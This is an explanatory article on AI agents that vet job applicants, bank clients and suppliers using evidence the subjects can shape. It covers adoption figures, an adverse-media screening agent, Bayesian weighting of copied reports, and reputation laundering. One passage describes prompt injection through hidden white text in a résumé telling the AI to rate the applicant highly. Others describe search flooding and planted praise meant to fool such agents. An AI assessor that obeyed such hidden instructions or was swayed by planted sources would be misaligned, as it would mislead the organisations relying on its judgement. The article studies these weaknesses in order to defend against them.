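# When AI systems assess people using evidence those people can shape

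## What AI assessors do and why their subjects can shape the evidence

Due diligence is the checking an organisation does before it commits to someone it does not know well. An employer looks into an applicant's work history before making an offer. A bank asks where a new customer's money comes from, and a manufacturer checks whether a parts supplier can deliver and will still be in business next year. Most of this work is reading documents such as application forms, references, news reports and company records. AI systems now do a growing share of it.

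The *subject* is the person or firm being assessed. The *assessor* is the organisation that makes the assessment and is responsible for it. An *assessing agent* is an AI system that searches for and reads information about the subject, then writes a judgement for the assessor. The agent is the assessor's tool, so a bank that turns a customer away because of an agent's report has made that decision itself and has whatever legal duties come with it.

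Subjects want a good result, and they wrote, paid for or could remove much of what the agent reads. Human investigators have always had this problem. But an agent runs the same procedure on every subject, so a trick that works once will probably work again.

In an invented case, a company that makes water pumps needs machined valve fittings, and a supplier with thirty staff has applied for the contract. The buyer has never dealt with this supplier, but it knows from earlier rounds that about one applicant in ten is unfit, meaning it would ship parts below specification or fail to deliver at all. The buyer's assessing agent can search the web and read a folder of documents from the supplier. A buyer who accepted every applicant would be right about nine times in ten, so the agent is useful only if it identifies some of the unfit applicants without rejecting many of the others.

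### Where assessing agents are in use

The best figures on AI adoption in hiring come from *The State of AI in HR 2026*, for which SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025. Of the respondents, 39% had AI somewhere in human resources (60% at employers with at least 5,000 staff), and 27% had it in recruiting. SHRM gives the sample as 1,908 people in its findings but 1,722 in its methodology. Recruiting includes tasks such as scheduling interviews and placing job advertisements, so the share of employers whose AI judges applicants must be somewhat below 27%.

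Other surveys give much higher numbers. HR Tech Feed's *1 in 3 Companies Anticipate AI Running Their Entire Hiring Process* covers an August 2025 Resume.org survey of 1,399 American workers who knew their company's hiring practices. In that survey, 57% of companies used AI in hiring, and 63% of those, or about 36% of all the companies, used it to research applicants. CPA Practice Advisor's *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions* has figures from another résumé company, MyPerfectResume, including 51% of employers who use AI to flag "risky" applicants such as those with career gaps. Both companies sell résumé help, which is easier to sell to people who fear a machine will read their résumés. SHRM also has an interest in a high number because it sells AI training, but it found the lowest one, which is a reason to prefer its figure.

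Even a minority of employers can process a large share of applications with AI, because the biggest employers adopt it the most. AI filters reject the vast majority of applications and only one in twenty reaches interview, according to The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026). Such a filter may read only what the applicant submitted. *Employers Are Using AI To Screen Job Seekers' Online Presence* (Michelle, 2026) describes a growing number of employers who also have AI analyse an applicant's public online activity before they make an offer.

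Banks talk about AI agents more than they use them. Reuters' *Wall Street banks ramp up digital assistants* (2026) describes banks competing to adopt agents for functions that include client vetting. Goldman Sachs has confirmed that it is building agents with the AI company Anthropic for client due diligence and onboarding, the process of taking on a new customer (Reuters' *Goldman Sachs teams up with Anthropic to automate banking tasks*, 2026). *Banks eye agentic AI to streamline KYC workflows* reports that JP Morgan planned to cut an onboarding process of up to five days to less than a minute, which is too short for a person to open and read the pages behind a check.

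Banks' use of AI agents is still more limited than their plans for them. KPMG (2026) found that 51% of American banks were piloting AI agents of any kind. Research by the consultancy Capgemini, reported in FinTech Global's *AI agents move from pilot to workforce in bank compliance*, found that 10% of financial institutions had deployed agents at scale, while 59% of banks named customer onboarding as a leading candidate for a large rollout. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise treating all such claims with skepticism because the industry has no clear definition of adoption and no agreed way to measure its returns.

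Supplier vetting is the use closest to the pump maker's. In *AI gains ground in third-party due diligence as vendor AI oversight trails*, Jaeger (2026) reports a survey in which more than half of organisations used AI to check third parties, but only 38% tracked how those third parties use or govern AI themselves. Many buyers therefore presumably cannot tell whether AI wrote the answers their own AI is reading. In *Compliance spend on AI rising, but fears about accuracy, reliability remain*, Hodge (2026) finds that spending on such tools is rising, although many of the organisations that pay for them are wary of the results.

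### How an agent gets from a name to a score

AI assessors that search the web tend to share one pipeline. A search engine takes a query and returns a ranked list of results, each with a snippet (the line or two of text under the title). A program fetches the text of the top pages, and a language model reads it and produces a score or a written report. Vendors of commercial screening systems seldom disclose how theirs work. Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), at the University of Luxembourg, describe each stage of their own system in *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* and release the code.

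The Luxembourg agent screens people for *adverse media*, meaning public reports that link a subject to crime, fraud or other misconduct. Banks run such searches as part of their checks against money laundering. The older method, a keyword search, would flag the word "arrested" even in a sentence about a project's arrested development, but a language model can distinguish the two meanings. The agent works in five steps.

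1. The agent builds a query from the subject's name, adding a date of birth or known affiliations if the assessor has them, and sends it to Google. It keeps the top ten results. A filter can drop some kinds of page, such as social media profiles and generic directories.
2. A crawler downloads the pages and strips out menus and advertisements. Any page that fails to load drops out of the calculation.
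3. The agent cuts the text into overlapping chunks of up to 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and stores each chunk as a list of numbers that roughly captures its meaning. It can then pull out the chunks that bear most closely on a given question.
4. For each page, the language model answers three questions with a number from 0 to 1 and a written justification. How confident is it that the page describes a person with this name? How negative is the description? How high-risk is the activity that the page attributes to the person? For the last two, the model may use only what the page states explicitly. The agent averages the answers to each question across all the pages.
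5. The model receives the questions, the page-by-page scores and the justifications, and answers a final question: how risky would it be to do business with this person? Its answer, again from 0 to 1, is the Adverse Media Index, which comes with a short explanation.

Chernakov and colleagues ran the agent on four groups of people, with three different language models. The "clean" group consisted of prolific computer scientists. Politically exposed persons are people who hold or have held prominent public office, which gives them more opportunity for corruption. The watchlisted group had drawn warnings, fines or bans from financial regulators, and the sanctioned group came from the United States Treasury's sanctions list. The mean scores were these:

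| Group | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| Politically exposed | 0.073 | 0.087 | 0.063 |
| Watchlisted | 0.179 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| Sanctioned | 0.863 | 0.819 | 0.730 |

The groups' average scores are in the right order, with a wide gap between the lowest and the highest. The watchlisted group's result is less reassuring, because regulators had acted against these people, yet their average score is much closer to the computer scientists' than to the sanctioned group's. Chernakov and colleagues regard this as suitably graduated risk, and some of it surely is, since a fine for late paperwork is far less serious than terrorist financing. Some of it may also reflect reports that the agent never found. The paper describes turning the index into a calibrated probability as an open problem, so a score of 0.17 does not mean a 17%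 chance of anything.

The experiment's task was also easy in one respect, because its subjects were well documented. Sanctions make news, and famous computer scientists' papers and university pages fill the search results for their names. A thirty-person machine shop has neither kind of record. The experiment also didn't include a group of subjects who had tried to improve their search results.

The researchers acknowledge that a damaging report will be "missed entirely" if a search engine does not index it or ranks it too low, and they list search engine optimization among the influences on coverage that are largely outside their control. Suppose that one of the ten pages reports a fraud conviction and scores 0.9 for negativity, while the other nine score zero. The average is 0.09, which looks harmless, but the final step can still detect the problem because the model receives the separate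 scores. If the report slips from tenth place to eleventh, the average falls to zero and the final step receives no sign of the conviction. A stronger language model would interpret the ten pages better, but it would still miss the report because it would be given the same pages.

Chernakov and colleagues list other limits. The agent can confuse people who share a name, and the wording of its first question does not help, since a page about a stranger with the same name may well describe "a person named [subject]". The model may invent a plausible justification. The system reads only English, and it gives a report from twenty years ago the same weight as one from last week.

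### Who controls the evidence

The evidence an agent finds depends heavily on who could put it there. It falls into four classes based on who controls it, shown here for the supplier of valve fittings.

| Who controls the evidence | Examples | What the supplier can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| The subject wrote it | Website, brochure, answers to the buyer's questionnaire | Claim anything, at almost no cost |
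| The subject bought or prompted it | Paid article in a trade magazine, award with an entry fee, reviews it asked customers to write, referees it picked | Choose who speaks, and often the wording |
| Anyone can add to it or edit it | Review sites, forums, wikis, open directories | Post under another name, as a rival also can |
| A party the subject cannot easily move holds it | Court judgments, credit bureau files, other firms' payment records, the buyer's own test of sample parts | Behave differently, or deceive or pressure the holder |

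*Subject-controlled evidence* is material that the subject can write, pay for, remove or arrange to have published. It includes all of the first two classes and an unknown part of the third.

The class depends on the item, not on where it appears. A newspaper site may carry a reporter's investigation next to an advertisement written as an article. A company register is an official source, but companies usually file the accounts in it themselves, so it is good evidence that a company made those claims and weaker evidence that they are true. Controlling what a page says is also different from controlling whether anyone sees it. The supplier cannot rewrite a local paper's report of a dispute over cracked fittings, but it may be able to push the report down the search rankings or persuade the paper to remove it.

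Much of the fourth class is not on the open web. In *Where to draw the line when using AI to vet potential clients?*, Pillay (2026) points out that a company may have "an excellent online reputation while consistently paying suppliers late", and that a firm under financial strain may keep honouring its obligations without anyone writing about it. Pillay recommends using credit bureaux, trade references and payment histories instead. Pillay is head of sales at Debtsource, a credit firm with an interest in that advice, but an agent that reads only public pages still does most of its reading where the subject has the most influence.

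Evidence that subjects control can still be useful. An honest supplier's website, for example, may be the only place that lists which machines the supplier owns. The value of a piece of evidence depends on how much more probable it is if the supplier is fit than if it is unfit, a ratio known as the likelihood ratio. A claim that any supplier can make without effort or risk is about equally probable either way.

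### Working on the search engine and on the model

Search engine optimization means writing, arranging and linking web pages so that a search engine ranks them higher. A subject whose pages fill the first ten results for its own name also pushes all other pages below the point where an agent like the Luxembourg one stops reading.

Generative engine optimization, or GEO, is the practice of writing web content so that AI systems retrieve, cite or recommend it. It aims to influence how a language model uses a page, beyond where the page ranks in search results. For example, a writer might phrase a claim to answer the exact question a buyer's AI agent is likely to ask.

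Prompt injection means placing text in material an AI will read to change what the AI does or concludes. For example, a job applicant might add an instruction to rate them highly, in white type on the white background of their résumé. The model would process the instruction like any other text, though a human reader couldn't see it.

It is hard to find an innocent explanation for hidden instructions, but good firms routinely optimise their pages for search. Suppose the pump maker's agent, built like the Luxembourg one, looks up the supplier and gets ten results. Four are pages from the supplier's website, and a fifth is a trade fair's exhibitor list with the supplier's description of itself. Two are magazine articles, one paid for and the other a lightly edited press release. The other three are a review site, an open directory and the company register, which has accounts the supplier filed.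 The agent finds nothing negative, so it returns a score close to zero. An unfit supplier that had spent a few weeks arranging these results would look the same as a sound one with a decent website.

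## Working out what a piece of evidence is worth

Before its agent reads anything, the pump maker has to decide what it wants to know about the supplier and how serious each kind of mistake would be. It is better to ask whether the supplier will ship fittings to specification, on time, for the two years of the contract than whether it is a good company. The second question is too loose, because an article about the supplier's apprenticeship scheme would count in its favour. With the first, the pump maker can check, for each page, whether an unfit supplier would be any less likely to have it.

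Suppose that an unfit supplier would cost the pump maker $200,000 in scrapped pumps and lost production, while turning away a fit one would cost $10,000 in further searching. (The supplier numbers in this section are made up to show the method.) Accepting then makes sense only if the supplier is at least 20 times as likely to be fit as unfit, so the chance that it is unfit must be below about 4.8%. If one applicant in ten is unfit, the expected loss without further evidence is $20,000 from accepting and $9,000 from rejecting, so the buyer needs evidence before accepting this supplier. A stationery buyer facing the same proportion of unfit applicants, for whom a bad supplier costs perhaps twice as much as a missed good one, could accept every applicant without reading their evidence.

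### Updating the odds

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The pump maker starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the supplier is fit. The chance that the supplier is unfit is 1 divided by 9 + 1, or 10%.

Suppose 60% of fit suppliers and 50% of unfit ones have a favourable article in the trade press. The likelihood ratio, fit over unfit, is 60/50, or 1.2. Finding such an article therefore raises the odds that a supplier is fit from 9:1 to 10.8:1, which lowers the chance that it is unfit only slightly, from 10% to about 8.5%.

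Suppose the agent finds ten favourable pages and treats each as a separate piece of evidence. Multiplying by 1.2 ten times raises the odds to almost 56 to 1 and cuts the chance of unfitness to about 1.8%, easily low enough to accept the supplier. This is correct only if the pages are independent, meaning that among suppliers of the same quality, those with one page are no more likely to have the others. If all ten pages repeat one press release, the chance of unfitness is still 8.5%.

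### Counting copies

Most cases fall between ten independent pages and ten copies. If the sources' errors are normally distributed and have a correlation of ρ, k sources are worth k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones, a standard formula cited in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026). Ten sources are worth about 1.2 independent ones when the correlation is 0.8, and about 1.8 when it is 0.5. At 0.5, adding more sources can't bring the total above 2.

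An assessor can't always work out how correlated two reports are by reading them more carefully. Bara (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* with two reports that are each right 70% of the time, on a question that starts at even odds. Both reports say yes. If one was copied from the other, the probability of yes is 70%, and if they are independent, it is 84.5%. The reports look identical in both cases, so no rule based only on the reports can give the right probability in both. The assessor also needs information about where the reports came from.

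Bara also measured the damage with a small language model that read memos about fictional companies and estimated their revenue. A formula that assumed the estimates were independent combined them into a range meant to contain the true figure 95% of the time. With one estimate, the range contained it 94% of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, the range was so narrow that it contained the true figure only 26% of the time. The formula worked well with 16 estimates that each came from a different memo.

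Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles. The true share is higher because their sample left out most of the possible matches. They then tested language models on false claims about invented people, so the models could judge the claims only from the news reports provided. Phi4 accepted 21% of the claims when one report backed each claim and 90% when three word-for-word reprints from different outlets did. Llama 3.2 went from 6% to 71%.

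Those are small models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger one, went from 64% to 76%, a rise that could be chance. It accepted none of the claims once a note identified the reports as reprints of one story. But without a note it accepted every false claim backed by three differently worded reports, and a subject can now have a press release reworded for almost nothing. Repetition can also outweigh a source's standing. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) set a government source against a single social media source, and showing the social media source's table twice could reverse a model's preference for the government one.

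Newer models do the arithmetic well when given the inputs. Shao and colleagues gave four models six reports from two sources and told them how reliable each report was and how strongly reports from the same source were related. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came very close to the exact probability. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave three pure copies the weight of 2.9 independent reports.

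A common remedy is to tell the model to count each source once, but this can discard real evidence. When the three reports from each source were independent, Opus and Sol followed the instruction and ignored two-thirds of the evidence, which raised their typical error from almost zero to about 21 percentage points. The instruction did help Haiku when the reports were copies. An agent on the open web has a harder task than any of these models, because nobody tells it how closely a trade magazine's article is related to a directory entry.

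Running several agents on the same supplier doesn't solve the problem either. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that agents that share a model, a search index or a tool may provide much less independent information than you would expect from their number. In Bara's experiment, errors in repeated readings by one model were correlated at about 0.72.

### What an empty search is worth

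Most searches for adverse media find nothing. Suppose that 95% of fit suppliers come up clean (the other 5% share a name with an offender or were falsely accused), and that 40% of unfit suppliers also come up clean because nobody reported their failures. The likelihood ratio is 95/40, or about 2.4. A clean search then raises the odds that a supplier is fit to about 21 to 1 and cuts the chance that it is unfit to about 4.5%, just low enough for the pump maker to accept.

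If unfit suppliers can hide damaging reports, more of them will appear to have clean records. Suppose 90% of unfit suppliers appear clean. The table shows the results for 1,000 applicants.

| Applicants | Clean search | Adverse report found |
|---|---|---|
| 900 fit | 855 | 45 |
| 100 unfit, no burying | 40 | 60 |
| 100 unfit, most reports buried | 90 | 10 |

With burying, 90 of the 945 applicants with a clean search are unfit, or about 9.5%, so the buyer learns almost nothing from a clean search. Burying also makes the remaining adverse reports less useful. The share of applicants with an adverse report who are unfit falls from 57% (60 of 105) to 18% (10 of 55), so a buyer who rejects everyone with an adverse report mostly rejects honest firms.

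For the share of unfit suppliers with a clean search to rise from 40% to 90%, five in six of those the search would have caught must hide the report. But the pump maker was so close to its limit that a clean search stops being sufficient once one in twenty of them can hide it.

Even 40% is probably too low for a thirty-person machine shop, since few journalists would write about it whatever it did. If 80% of unfit shops that size come up clean without hiding anything, a shop with a clean search still has about an 8.6% chance of being unfit. The same search on a large listed company would be much stronger evidence.

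Language models often miss this point about coverage. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 2,500 pairs of questions in which only the completeness of the source changes. For example, a model asked whether a conference had a certain paper should answer "no" if the title is missing from the official index of every paper, but "unknown" if it is missing from the top twenty results of a keyword search. Models from three families often answered "no" from partial sources, especially when the text did not state outright that the source was partial. Changing the instructions mostly replaced this error with the opposite one, in which models would not answer "no" even when the source was complete.

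An agent that has read ten search results is in the same position as the person with the keyword search. It can report what it searched and found, but the assessor has to estimate how often an unfit supplier would pass the same search.

### Signals that cost more to fake

The supplier's own evidence also needs a likelihood ratio. Since the 1970s, economists have studied when evidence from an interested party is informative. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) divides what an employer can observe about an applicant into *indices*, which the applicant can't change, and *signals*, which the applicant can. Spence argues that a signal distinguishes good applicants from bad ones only if good applicants need less time, money or effort to acquire it.

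In Spence's example, one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and another is worth 2. Education makes neither group more productive, but y units of it cost the first group y and the second only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a set amount of education, y\*, and 1 to everyone else. After paying for that education, a less productive worker is left with 2 − y\* and a more productive worker with 2 − y\*/2. Either could get 1 with no education, so the less productive worker is better off without it if y\* is above 1, and the more productive worker is better off getting it if y\* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly, and a stricter requirement within that range costs the productive workers more but gives the employer no new information.

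If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it, however expensive it was. Likewise, an industry award with a $3,000 entry fee is weak evidence about the supplier because an unfit firm pays the same fee. An outside audit of the supplier's quality procedures is stronger evidence if a well-run firm could pass immediately, while a badly run one would first have to rebuild its procedures or find a lenient auditor.

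Differences in how hard it is for people to produce a piece of evidence can disappear quickly. Tailoring an application to a particular job used to take effort, and on the freelancing site Freelancer.com it was a useful signal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that before language models spread, an application that was better tailored by one standard deviation raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the asking price by $26, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. Afterwards, employers would pay far less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish the job. When Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which applications carried no information, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

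In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied what happened when the same site introduced an AI writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so people who still did the work themselves lost much of the benefit. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which summarise past jobs on the site, and the correlation between those scores and replies rose by 22%. This may favour established workers over newcomers.

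Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion, so the losses in Galdin and Silbert's simulation are best read as an estimate of what would happen if the signal vanished completely. For the pump maker, a supplier's polished, specific answers to a questionnaire used to be evidence that someone competent had spent an afternoon on them, but they may not be now.

### When silence counts against a subject

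An assessor can also learn from what a subject leaves out. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and can't lie about it, but may stay silent or be vague. If the label reads "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If there is no label, the buyer assumes the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number, even when it is low. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product.

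Suppose the pump maker asks for the supplier's latest independent inspection report and gets no reply. If every supplier has a report and nobody can forge one, silence is strong evidence that the supplier is unfit. But perhaps 30% of suppliers, fit or unfit, have never been inspected. If every fit supplier with a report sends it and every unfit one withholds it, then 30% of fit suppliers and all unfit ones will be silent. Silence therefore lowers the odds that the supplier is fit from 9:1 to 2.7:1, which is a 27% chance that it is unfit. That is a reason to ask more questions, but nearly three in four silent suppliers are fit.

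Milgrom acknowledges that his assumptions are strong. He assumes that the salesman can't misreport anything and that the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Forgery breaks the argument. Once unfit suppliers can easily produce a convincing inspection report, the buyer learns little from receiving one, and the only suppliers who stay silent may be honest shops that never had an inspection.

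Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only a few pieces of data. The salesman then shows the best ones, and the buyer should assume that everything else is no better than the worst of those shown. The same reasoning applies to references. Suppose an unfit supplier satisfies three customers in ten. If it has forty customers, about a dozen will be happy, and it can easily name three. If it has only four, the chance that at least three are happy is about 8%. Three good references are therefore much stronger evidence from a firm with four customers than from one with forty, unless the pump maker gets the full customer list and chooses whom to call.

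Disclosure doesn't work for qualities that are too hard to describe or check. Grossman suggests looking at warranties instead, since a seller of bad products expects to pay out more often. For example, a promise to cover the cost of every rejected batch is expensive for an unfit supplier to keep. The promise is weaker evidence if the supplier may be unable to pay, because a firm that expects to be bankrupt before claims arrive can offer any warranty.

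### When skill at gaming blurs the evidence

In Spence's example, people differ in only one hidden way, their productivity. Real subjects also differ in how well they can make themselves look good. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, give each person two hidden traits. One is the *natural action*, what the person would do if nobody were judging. The other is *gaming ability*, which determines how easily the person can improve on that action for show. The observer sees only the result and can't tell which trait produced it. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) applies this to web search, where the natural action is how relevant a site really is and gaming ability covers its owners' skill at search engine optimization and their willingness to do it.

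If a score adds real quality and polish together, a supplier with 8 points of quality and 2 of polish gets 10, and so does one with 4 points of quality and 6 of polish. In Frankel and Kartik's model, raising the stakes makes this worse because people game more, so the observer learns more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. Letting more observers see the action can have the same effect. If fifty buyers' agents start to rely on one trade directory, suppliers will have more reason to work on their entries, and the directory may become less useful to the buyer who relied on it first. Researchers in strategic classification look for scoring rules that take this gaming into account.

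The evidence is mixed. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) compared similar Brazilian students who took the same test either as a low-stakes school assessment or as an entrance exam for top universities. Higher stakes widened the score gap between rich and poor students, which fits with richer students paying for test preparation. Yet the high-stakes scores better predicted how students did at university. One plausible reason is that preparing for a test builds some of the knowledge or habits that a university course requires.

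The effect of gaming a measure depends on what the subject has to do to game it. A supplier that tidies up its inspection procedures because an audit is coming may ship better fittings as a result, but one that hires a search consultant won't.

### Ranking evidence by the cost of faking it

The pump maker will rarely have good figures for its likelihood ratios, but it can usually roughly rank its evidence. For each relevant item, it should estimate how much more an unfit supplier would have to spend than a fit one to produce it, and compare that extra cost with the contract's value. An extra $500 will deter very few firms from faking evidence for a $500,000 contract.

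The cost matters because it limits how many unfit suppliers will fake the item. If half of them can and would, then at least half of unfit suppliers will have it, and its likelihood ratio can't be higher than 2. More generally, if a share m of unfit suppliers would fake an item, its likelihood ratio is at most 1/m. The pump maker needs to go from odds of 9 to 1 to odds of 20 to 1, so no single item that half of unfit suppliers would fake can be enough. Here is a rough order for the supplier's evidence, weakest first:

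| Evidence | Extra cost to an unfit supplier |
|---|---|
| Website claims and tailored questionnaire answers | Almost none |
| Paid article or award with an entry fee | Almost none, since a fit supplier pays the same fee |
| Three references that the supplier picked | Small if it has many customers, larger if it has few |
| Outside audit of quality procedures | Rebuilding the procedures, or finding a lenient auditor |
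| Two years of payment records from other firms | Paying its bills on time for two years |
| The buyer's test of parts it picked from a production run | Making that run to specification |

The order applies only to evidence that bears on the buyer's question. Payment records are hard to fake, but they are better evidence that the supplier will stay in business than that its fittings will fit. The order also puts new firms at a disadvantage, because a shop that opened last year can't have two years of payment records. Suitable and unsuitable new firms are about equally likely to lack these records, so their absence should barely change the buyer's estimate of the firm. The buyer can test a batch of parts instead.

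## Checking for bought praise and buried reports

*Reputation laundering* means making a damaging record look clean by adding praise and removing or burying bad reports. It does most harm when a search finds no bad reports, because the assessor can't tell whether they never existed or were removed or buried.

People have sold help with burying bad search results for years. In September 2010, about a year after Jeffrey Epstein left jail following a conviction for sex crimes involving a minor, he received an email offering to make the bad Google results for his name "basically disappear". He accepted in less than two hours, according to Hsu and Bensinger (2026), in *Inside Jeffrey Epstein's push to cleanse his past online*. Reputation firms seldom discuss their methods, and the fullest account of those methods comes from a leak.

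### The Eliminalia leak

Eliminalia was a Barcelona company, founded in 2013, that promised to "erase your past". Forbidden Stories, a French nonprofit that runs joint investigations by journalists, received nearly 50,000 of its internal documents. Rueckert (2023), in *The Gravediggers*, counts around 1,500 current and former clients in 50 countries. OCCRP, a network of investigative reporters who had the same files, puts the number at over 1,400 in *Eliminalia* (2023). Clients typically listed the links they wanted removed, so the two accounts together give a rough price per link.

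| Client | Paid | Links targeted | Price per link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area S.p.A., an Italian surveillance company | At least €100,000 | 72 | About €1,400 |
| Grupo Altavista, a Mexican technology group | €12,000 to €13,000 | 13 | About €950 |
| Malchas Tetruashvili, a convicted money launderer | €30,000 | 79 | About €380 |
| Pedro Haces Barba, a Mexican union leader | €110,000 | About 300 | About €370 |

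These prices are for attempts, some of which failed. Still, a supplier with one bad story in a local paper could presumably have paid about €1,000 for an attempt to bury it, which is very little compared with a $500,000 contract.

The Altavista order shows how an attempt to remove an article could proceed. In January 2018 Daniel Sánchez, a reporter at the small Mexican news site Página 66, published an investigation of an Altavista subsidiary that had won a state surveillance contract. That August, callers who said they were lawyers began asking him to take the article down, and Altavista hired Eliminalia in April 2019. Sánchez later received an email that cited European data protection law and bore the signature of a European Union "Compliance Department". He kept the article up.

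Then someone put a copy of the article on another site, with a false author and an earlier date, and complained to Página 66's American hosting company that Sánchez had stolen it. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a host avoids liability by acting on such complaints at once. The host told Sánchez to remove the article or lose the whole site, and he removed it. Fighting the complaint would have meant appearing in an Arizona court, which he couldn't afford. The man named as the complainant denies filing it and says someone misused his name.

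Eliminalia sent other publishers legal threats from "Raul Soto", who claimed to represent the European Commission. According to Rueckert, Soto was a pseudonym for an employee in Ukraine. Other people in the trade may have used fake lawsuits to obtain court orders against search results, a suspicion that Fortune (2016) covered.

When Eliminalia couldn't remove a report, it tried to bury it. In one contract that OCCRP saw, it promised to push the "unwanted information" to the third page of search results. Qurium, a Swedish nonprofit that hosts independent media, found 622 fake news sites, with names such as London Uncensored and Taiwan Times, that carried 3,350 articles naming Eliminalia's clients. The sites also ran stories stolen from real newspapers, which made the sites look authentic. Soon after Area signed its contract, its name began to appear in articles about K-pop and blockchain.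 To push such pages up the rankings, a guest account posted 7,000 comments containing more than 2 million hidden links on a Massachusetts community college's student forum. Google disputes that links like these guarantee a better ranking.

Some articles described an invented person with the client's name. For example, a search for a pilot whom authorities had accused of working with drug cartels returned stories about a chihuahua expert. Prosecutors later dropped all the charges against the pilot. The Luxembourg agent can confuse people who share a name, so it could average the chihuahua stories with the reports about the pilot.

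### How flooding defeats an average

Suppose an agent scores the top ten search results about a person from 0 to 1 for how negative they are, giving three adverse reports 0.9 each and seven harmless pages 0.05 each. The average is (3 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.05)/10, or 0.305. If a reputation firm publishes two new pages that also score 0.05 and push two of the reports out of the top ten, the average falls to 0.135, although the person has done nothing different.

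An obvious remedy is to read more results, but this doesn't repair the average.

| What the agent reads | Adverse pages | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 results, before flooding | 3 | 0.305 | 0.9 |
| First 10 results, after two reports drop out | 1 | 0.135 | 0.9 |
| First 10 results, after all three drop out | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First 30 results, after flooding | 3 | 0.135 | 0.9 |

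With thirty results the agent finds all three reports again, but the 27 harmless pages bring the average score to the same 0.135. An assessor that searches deeper should therefore also look at the highest score, or at a list of every adverse page. A high score on one page may come from a false accusation or from a report about another person with the same name, so someone should read the page rather than reject the subject because of the score.

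How deep to search depends on how much the subject could spend. Eliminalia aimed to push unwanted pages to the third page of results, which begins after the twentieth result. The American firm Terakeet aimed higher when it worked for Goldman Sachs's top lawyer, Kathryn Ruemmler, whose ties to Epstein had drawn criticism. It reportedly wanted at least 80% of the first 30 Google results for her to be favourable, with Goldman paying $5 million to $10 million a year, according to a letter to the bank quoted by the Office of Rep. Krishnamoorthi (2026), a US congressman. That target would leave at most six unfavourable pages in the first 30 results, and an agent that stops at ten might see none of them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How a secretive firm tried (and failed)* (2026) describes how the effort backfired and the campaign itself became news. A thirty-person machine shop would have far fewer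 pages to bury, though it couldn't spend nearly as much.

### Praise from sources that look independent

Planted praise is more convincing in a publication the assessor already trusts. Press Gazette, a British magazine about journalism, has been looking for finance writers who may not exist. Rijo (2026), in *Press Gazette finds four more crypto writers it cannot verify exist*, puts the total above eight. Forbes, Entrepreneur and CIO had published articles under the latest four names, and two agencies named as the writers' employers deny employing them. Nobody has established who wrote the articles. But an outlet that doesn't know whether its contributor is real can hardly know who is paying them, so a profile in a famous magazine is weaker evidence than it looks.

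Wikipedia is an attractive target because so many people and AI systems rely on it. In 2011 a user called Biggleswiki deleted a mention of a businessman's drugs conviction from his university days. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Revealed* (2011) traced the account to a computer at Bell Pottinger, a public relations firm that represented the businessman and had made hundreds of changes to its clients' entries in a year.

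Firms have since become more careful. In January 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* reported that Portland Communications, another London firm, had paid a contractor to edit Wikipedia for its clients over about a decade. The report draws on six former employees and on the edits themselves. In the entry on Qatar, the editors deleted criticism, qualified it or put it below more favourable material. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher quoted in Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026), says that small edits are more credible because readers hardly notice them. Portland says its policy is to adhere strictly to social media platforms' guidelines.

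Reputation firms now also offer to change what chatbots say about a client. Jones (2026), in *How to fix what ChatGPT and Gemini say about you*, promotes one such firm and describes the method as "Fix those sources, and you fix the answer." However, *Can You Pay to Remove Negative Info From ChatGPT?* (2026), from the public relations trade site Everything-PR, reviewed eight brands and found guarantees for removing web pages but none for changing AI answers. According to PPC Land, OpenAI says it works to detect and disrupt low-credibility sources.

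If the pump maker asks a chatbot about the supplier, the chatbot may therefore summarize the same planted pages, and that summary shouldn't count as a second opinion. A chatbot may occasionally provide information that a search misses, because a model can retain details from a report that someone deleted after the model was trained. But it can also attribute a namesake's arrest to the wrong person, so any such detail is only a lead to check in an archive.

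### Donations and honours

Gifts to universities can buy genuine praise. *Paying for a World Class Affiliation* (Cooley, Prelec and colleagues, 2021) describes Dmitri Firtash, a Ukrainian businessman whose charity gave Cambridge University more than £6 million. The university awarded him a medal for outstanding philanthropy in 2012. His lawyers had earlier cited the gift as evidence of his ties to Britain when he sued the Kyiv Post for libel there, but the judge dismissed the case. A United States grand jury later indicted him over an alleged racketeering operation. He denies wrongdoing.

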